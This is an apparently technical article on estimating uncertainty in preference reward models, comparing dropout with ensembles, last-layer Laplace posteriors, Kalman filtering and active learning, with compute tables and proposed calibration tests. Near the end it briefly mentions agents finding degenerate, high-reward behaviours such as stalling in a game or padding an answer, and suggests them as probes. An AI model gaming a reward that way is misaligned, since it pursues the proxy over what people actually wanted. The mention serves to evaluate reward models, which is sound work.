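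With a 12-billion-parameter model, ordinary training scored 85.3 on RewardBench. The initial weights alone raised this to 86.4, the second stage alone to 89.1, and the two together to 90.2. Most of the gain thus came from the trusted examples. Zhang and colleagues also replaced dropout with other uncertainty estimates while keeping the rest of the first stage the same, which makes this the most direct test of dropout in a language reward model:

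| Source of uncertainty for the initial weights | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 85.3 |
| Sigmoid-based estimate | 85.2 |
| Ensemble | 86.1 |
| Dropout | 86.4 |

Dropout did at least as well as the ensemble with less computation, but its lead is only 0.3 points, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. They also weight whole datasets rather than single examples, to save computation. With five datasets, the experiment tests whether dropout can supply five useful averages, which is much easier than picking out individual comparisons.

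As one check on individual examples, Zhang and colleagues compared 1,000 hard pairs, whose two responses had received similar human ratings, with 1,000 pairs whose ratings they had corrupted with random noise. The average variance was 0.23 for the hard pairs and 0.14 for the corrupted ones, while the average mismatch was 0.34 for the hard pairs and 0.62 for the corrupted ones. With $c = 1$, a typical hard pair would get about 1.45 times the weight of a typical corrupted pair. The difference in variance would contribute a factor of only 1.09, and the difference in mismatch a factor of 1.32. The hard pairs were also chosen to be close calls, so their higher variance doesn't show that the model lacks data about such pairs.

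### Keeping track of what people have labelled

The clearest reduction in the number of labels needed came from a method without dropout. Yarin Gal, who introduced Monte Carlo dropout with Ghahramani, helped develop it. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble of small networks on the frozen features of a language model. Each network has only a few million parameters, and the language model has to process each text just once, so the ensemble also takes little compute.

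They attribute earlier failures, including Gleave and Irving's, to biased approximate posteriors as well as redundant batches. To address this, they add a bonus to the information gain for prompts from thinly covered parts of the language model's feature space. For each candidate, the algorithm counts the nearby prompts already in the training set or the current batch, and the bonus falls as this count rises.

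The method needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random choice on summaries of Reddit posts and 68 per cent fewer on summaries of news articles. Unlike the dropout spread, the count gives the selection rule a record of where people have already provided labels, but it ignores what the labels were, much like the matrix $H$ without its weights. The bonus does not depend on the ensemble, so a designer could also add it to an information gain computed from dropout masks.

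## What dropout saves, and how to check whether it is good enough

The main argument for dropout is that it saves compute, because one trained network replaces a whole ensemble. How much it saves depends on where the masks are applied and how the work is divided between training the network and scoring the pool. Several newer methods use about as little compute, and some of them give uncertainty estimates that shrink as labels are added.

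### Counting passes

A clip pass is one forward run of the network over one clip. Training also needs a backward run to compute gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward run, so one training step on a comparison of two clips takes about six clip passes. If a designer has 100 comparisons and goes through them 100 times, training one network takes about 60,000 clip passes. The designer then scores a pool of 150,000 pairs with either seven networks or 30 masks. The pairs may all come from the same 1,000 clips, or each pair may have two clips of its own, for a total of 300,000 clips.

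| Clip passes | Ensemble of 7 | Dropout in every layer | Dropout in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 420,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Scoring 1,000 clips | 7,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Total with 1,000 clips | 427,000 | 90,000 | 61,000 |
| Scoring 300,000 clips | 2,100,000 | 9,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Total with 300,000 clips | 2,520,000 | 9,060,000 | 360,000 |

With masks in the last layer only, dropout takes a seventh as much computation as the ensemble in both cases, because the extra masks add very little. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size Zhou and Biyik used, the connections between the hidden layers alone take 204,800 multiplications for a 50-step clip, and 30 last-layer masks add 1,920.

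With masks in every layer, whether dropout saves compute depends on the size of the pool. If training one network takes compute $T$ and one pass over every clip in the pool takes $S$, the ensemble takes $7(T+S)$ and dropout takes $T+30S$, so dropout takes less only if $T$ is more than about 3.8 times $S$. With 1,000 clips, training takes most of the compute, and dropout needs about a fifth as much as the ensemble. With 300,000 clips, scoring takes most of it, and dropout needs 3.6 times as much as the ensemble because it makes 30 passes over each clip instead of seven.

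A designer can avoid most of the scoring computation by scoring only a random 10,000 of the 150,000 pairs. The best pair in that sample will, on average, be about the 15th best in the whole pool. Labelling in batches instead reduces the training per label, since one round of training then serves many labels.

Last-layer masks can take a lot of computation in language models. When the reward comes from direct preference optimisation, the final layer outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. With 1,024 hidden units and 150,000 vocabulary tokens, each mask takes about 154 million multiplications per token of text. Thirty masks take 4.6 billion, more than seven full passes through a model with 600 million parameters.

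### Heads on shared features

Most of an ensemble's compute goes to training the same body several times. An ensemble of heads (small networks on shared frozen features) avoids this. Each of the 20 heads in *RewardUQ* has two layers of 128 units. With 1,024 input features, they have about 3 million weights in total, or half a per cent of a 600-million-parameter model. The dropout method in the same comparison fine-tunes the whole language model, so it was one of the two methods that needed the most compute.

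Whether the heads' spread shrinks with more data depends on how they are trained. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, so that their predictions still differ where there is no data. Because this penalty has a fixed coefficient and is added to the average loss, copying the whole dataset leaves the spread unchanged, so Osband and colleagues' duplication argument applies here too.

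Making the coefficient proportional to $1/N$ overcorrects. In the earlier speed example, where people choose the faster clip 80 per cent of the time, the posterior standard deviation after 100 comparisons is 0.24. Heads whose starting weights are drawn with a variance of 1 have a spread of only about 0.06, because they all train on the same labels and differ only in what remains of their starting weights. If each head also trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, the spread rises to 0.24. So an ensemble of heads can have roughly the right spread, at least in a simple case, but it needs random starts, resampling and a penalty that weakens as the number of comparisons grows. The frozen features must also capture whatever people care about.

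### A Gaussian posterior on the last layer

A designer who wants to keep a single network can replace the dropout masks with the Laplace approximation for the last layer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) does this for a language reward model whose final layer has about 512 parameters. The network is trained as usual, and then the curvature matrix $H$ is computed for those parameters only. This matrix has about 260,000 entries (512 × 512), so it is easy to store and invert.

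Computing $H$ takes one forward pass over all the labelled comparisons, and the designer has to repeat it whenever the features change. For 100 comparisons, that is 200 clip passes, compared with 60,000 for training. Scoring with 30 weight vectors drawn from the resulting Gaussian then takes exactly as much compute as scoring with 30 last-layer masks.

As in the linear case, the variance falls roughly as $1/N$ in directions that the comparisons cover. The method assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that a single Gaussian describes the plausible weights. Like last-layer dropout, it also assumes that the features are right.

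Cercola and colleagues compared their last-layer method with a Gaussian process on a standard optimisation problem, using only comparisons to learn. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the last-layer method completed all 4,000. This shows that the last-layer method needs less memory than a Gaussian process, but not that it beats dropout. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies classical experimental design, a set of rules for picking the most informative measurements, to the last layer of a reward model, and reports strong and stable results across several datasets and base models.

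An uncertainty estimate can shrink at the right rate and still be the wrong size. *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$, which are never above 0.25, so its $H$ is at least four times too large in well-covered directions and its standard deviation is at most half of what it should be. It then multiplies this standard deviation by 0.5 to form intervals, but multiplies the spread of dropout and of the head ensemble by 2.

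### A Kalman filter in a few directions

Zhou and Biyik's method avoids retraining altogether. They train the network briefly on eight comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. A singular value decomposition of the snapshots gives 200 directions in which the weights can vary. From then on, the method keeps a Gaussian distribution over positions along those directions and updates it once for each new label. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, $g$ the gradient of the predicted probability and $v$ the assumed noise in an answer, the update in its simplest form is

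$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma g\, g^\top \Sigma}{g^\top \Sigma g + v}.$$

Each label reduces the variance along the direction that matters for that comparison. The matrix has only 40,000 entries, and the method does not need to revisit old comparisons.

The uncertainty shrinks by construction, but not exactly as a posterior's would. Zhou and Biyik set $v$, the assumed variance of an answer, to 0.07 for every pair, but the true variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when people split evenly. The filter therefore treats answers about closely matched pairs as much more precise than they are. It also adds 0.0001 to every variance before each update so the model can keep learning. This stops the variance from reaching zero in directions with data, but in directions without data it makes the variance double from its initial 0.07 after 700 labels.

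Performance was sensitive to all these noise settings. With a wide prior and a small $v$, the fit to held-out labels improved over the first few queries and then got steadily worse. The method also assumes that 200 directions are enough and that one Gaussian can describe the annotator's preferences. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models the size of large language models.

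### Running times

In Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, the filter took 12.1 minutes when it chose its own comparisons and 9.9 minutes with random ones. A Laplace approximation over the whole network took about 354 minutes either way. Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer took 780 minutes with chosen comparisons and 572 with random ones. The filter was roughly five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks.

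The filter was also faster than dropout, although dropout trains only one network. Dropout updates every weight, and after each new label it trains again on all the earlier labels. In tests on ordinary processors, the filter remained faster than both dropout and the ensemble as Zhou and Biyik increased the number of samples and the size of the network.

Their set-up favours the filter, because the methods received 60 labels one at a time and dropout had to retrain after each. With batches of ten, dropout would retrain only six times, while the filter would still make 60 updates. Scoring the pool took only about two of the filter's twelve minutes, so the large differences between methods came mostly from updating the model. Dropout needs less computation than a full ensemble, but a designer who can use one of these alternatives gains little by choosing dropout for that reason alone.

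### Does the spread respond to data?

The quickest way for a designer who already has a dropout model to check its spread is to duplicate the data. The designer first trains the network on the original comparisons and records the standard deviation of the return difference for a few hundred pairs. They then train a new network for the same number of steps on four copies of each comparison, and measure again. A posterior's standard deviation would halve on pairs similar to the labelled ones. If the dropout spread stays the same, it doesn't reflect the number of labels. The spread may even rise if the weight decay falls as $1/N$. With 30 masks, the sampling error for a single pair is about 13 per cent, which is small enough to detect a halving.

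Copied labels test only the arithmetic of the training objective. Real labels can also change the features, so the spread is worth tracking as they arrive. One way is to measure the standard deviation of the return difference on a fixed pool of pairs that nobody will label, after 250, 1,000 and 4,000 comparisons. The posterior standard deviation should halve at each step in the directions that the comparisons cover. Information gain is a less suitable measure because it can fall even if the standard deviation doesn't.

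The pool should contain some pairs that resemble the labelled ones and some that don't. If the spread falls by the same proportion in both groups, the likely cause is a change that affects the whole network, such as smaller weights or a lower learned dropout rate. The spread is then a poor guide to where labels are missing, even if its average falls at the right speed.

### Does the spread add anything to the margin?

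The plain margin is the absolute difference in predicted return with dropout turned off. It takes one forward pass and no masks, so the spread across masks is worth computing only if it improves on the margin.

Whether the winner of a pair is in doubt depends on the spread relative to the margin, not on the spread alone. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide interval may still settle which response is better. If a return difference lies between 2 and 8, the winner is clear. An interval from −0.5 to 1 is much narrower but leaves the winner in doubt, so a label on that pair is more useful for getting winners right. Their method chooses labels to reduce the largest ratio of uncertainty to margin. Dropout disagreement depends on the same kind of ratio, but their uncertainty comes from a matrix like $H$ and falls as labels arrive.

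Their criterion requires many labels when two responses are almost equally good, even though ranking them wrongly would hardly matter. If the true return difference is 0.05, reducing the standard deviation to half of that takes about 6,400 labels on that pair alone.

One way to test the spread is to group held-out labelled comparisons by margin and, within each group, compare the error rates of pairs with high and low spread. At a margin of 1, the predicted winner should win 73 per cent of the time if there is almost no uncertainty, but only about 65 per cent if the return difference has a standard deviation of 2. Detecting a gap of this size takes roughly 500 pairs on each side. If the error rates are the same, the masks provide no information beyond the margin. The test is misleading without the grouping, because even a perfect model makes most of its errors on pairs with small margins,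 so both the margin and the spread would seem to predict errors.

*RewardUQ* reports the shares of confident right and wrong predictions, which suggests another version of this check. We first count the confident errors when a prediction counts as confident if its margin exceeds twice the spread. We then count them again using one fixed margin threshold for all pairs, set so that the same number of predictions count as confident. If the fixed threshold gives no more errors, the spread isn't helping.

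The decisive test of dropout for choosing queries is to run the query loop with at least three arms on the same dropout network: pairs chosen using the masks, pairs with the smallest margins, and random pairs. Comparing a dropout loop with random queries on a different network, as in Shin and colleagues' experiments, mixes the effect of choosing pairs with the effect of how well each network fits. If masks and margins improve equally on random choice, the designer can use margins alone without losing the improvement.

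All arms should start from the same initial comparisons and random seeds. If the difference in accuracy between two arms has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across runs, three runs give a standard error of 1.2 points and twelve runs give 0.6. Most differences that matter here are no more than a few points, so three runs are rarely enough.

### Behaviour unlike the training data

A model can pass all of these tests on familiar pairs and still give no warning about unfamiliar ones. The designer can check for this by leaving out every comparison from one recognisable group, such as prompts about medicine or clips of a robot on its back, and training on the rest. The spread should be clearly higher on the missing group than on familiar pairs with similar margins, and should fall once the designer adds those comparisons back. If it is no higher, the spread can't serve as a warning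 that an agent has moved into behaviour nobody has judged.

Random noise is a poor probe because it often produces unusually large features, and in the last-layer formula, doubling every feature difference doubles the spread. The spread can therefore be large because of the size of the features, even if the network doesn't detect that the input is unfamiliar. For a reward model that will train an agent, better probes are degenerate behaviours the agent might discover, such as stalling in a game or padding an answer. Some of these should have a high predicted reward, since training will push the agent towards them.

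### Choosing the dropout rate

Designers usually choose a dropout rate by held-out likelihood. They train a network at each of several rates, average each network's predicted probabilities over dropout masks, and keep the rate that gives the held-out labels the highest average log-probability. The held-out set should share no clips or prompts with the training set, and designers should repeat the search as the data grow. *RewardUQ* tried rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, discarded settings with poor calibration, and kept the remaining one with the highest ranking score.

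This is a sensible way to get good predictions, but it doesn't determine the spread. The likelihood of a single label depends only on the average probability, and different combinations of mean and spread can give the same average. For example, the first clip has an 80 per cent chance of being preferred if the return difference is exactly 1.39, and approximately the same chance if the return difference has a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 2. Scoring held-out labels one at a time can't distinguish these two cases.

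The speed example shows how far the chosen rate can be from the right one. People choose the faster clip 80 per cent of the time, but the designer has only ten training comparisons, in which the faster clip might win seven, eight or nine times by chance. Suppose the designer has plenty of held-out labels for choosing the rate, and uses a weak prior:

| Wins for the faster clip, out of 10 | Best dropout rate | Dropout standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation |
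|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Ten comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty in every row, but with seven or eight wins the best dropout rate is zero, because the network isn't overconfident and any dropout makes its predictions worse. With nine wins the network predicts 90 per cent, and a rate of 0.25 brings the average prediction back to 80. The search therefore finds the amount of noise that corrects this network's overconfidence, rather than the amount of uncertainty that the ten comparisons leave.

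A designer who needs the dropout spread to be the right size could multiply it by a constant fitted on held-out groups of related comparisons. This would correct the average size at one point in training, but the constant would need refitting as labels accumulate. It also would not change which pairs have the largest spread.

### Where dropout is still defensible

Dropout needs only the trained weights, whereas the other low-compute methods need the original comparisons. A Gaussian posterior on the last layer uses them to compute $H$, and an ensemble uses them for training. Someone who downloads a reward model may have neither the comparisons nor the means to retrain it. If its developers trained it with dropout, switching the masks back on is a reasonable way to get some variation in its scores. The variational argument doesn't apply if they trained it without dropout.

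Dropout can also roughly screen for close calls, for instance to decide which pairs to send to a second annotator. This use needs only an approximate ranking, and a mistake results in one unnecessary label. The plain margin takes even less compute, so the dropout masks are worth using only if they outperformed it in the test above.

The third use is as a baseline in research. Studies of new methods should include dropout because it is popular, but a badly tuned version makes the new method look better than it is. A fair test tunes the dropout rate, applies each mask to both clips in a pair, and includes a run that chooses queries at random with the same dropout network. It should also report training and scoring times separately, because a dropout model that is quick to train may still be slow to use on a large pool.
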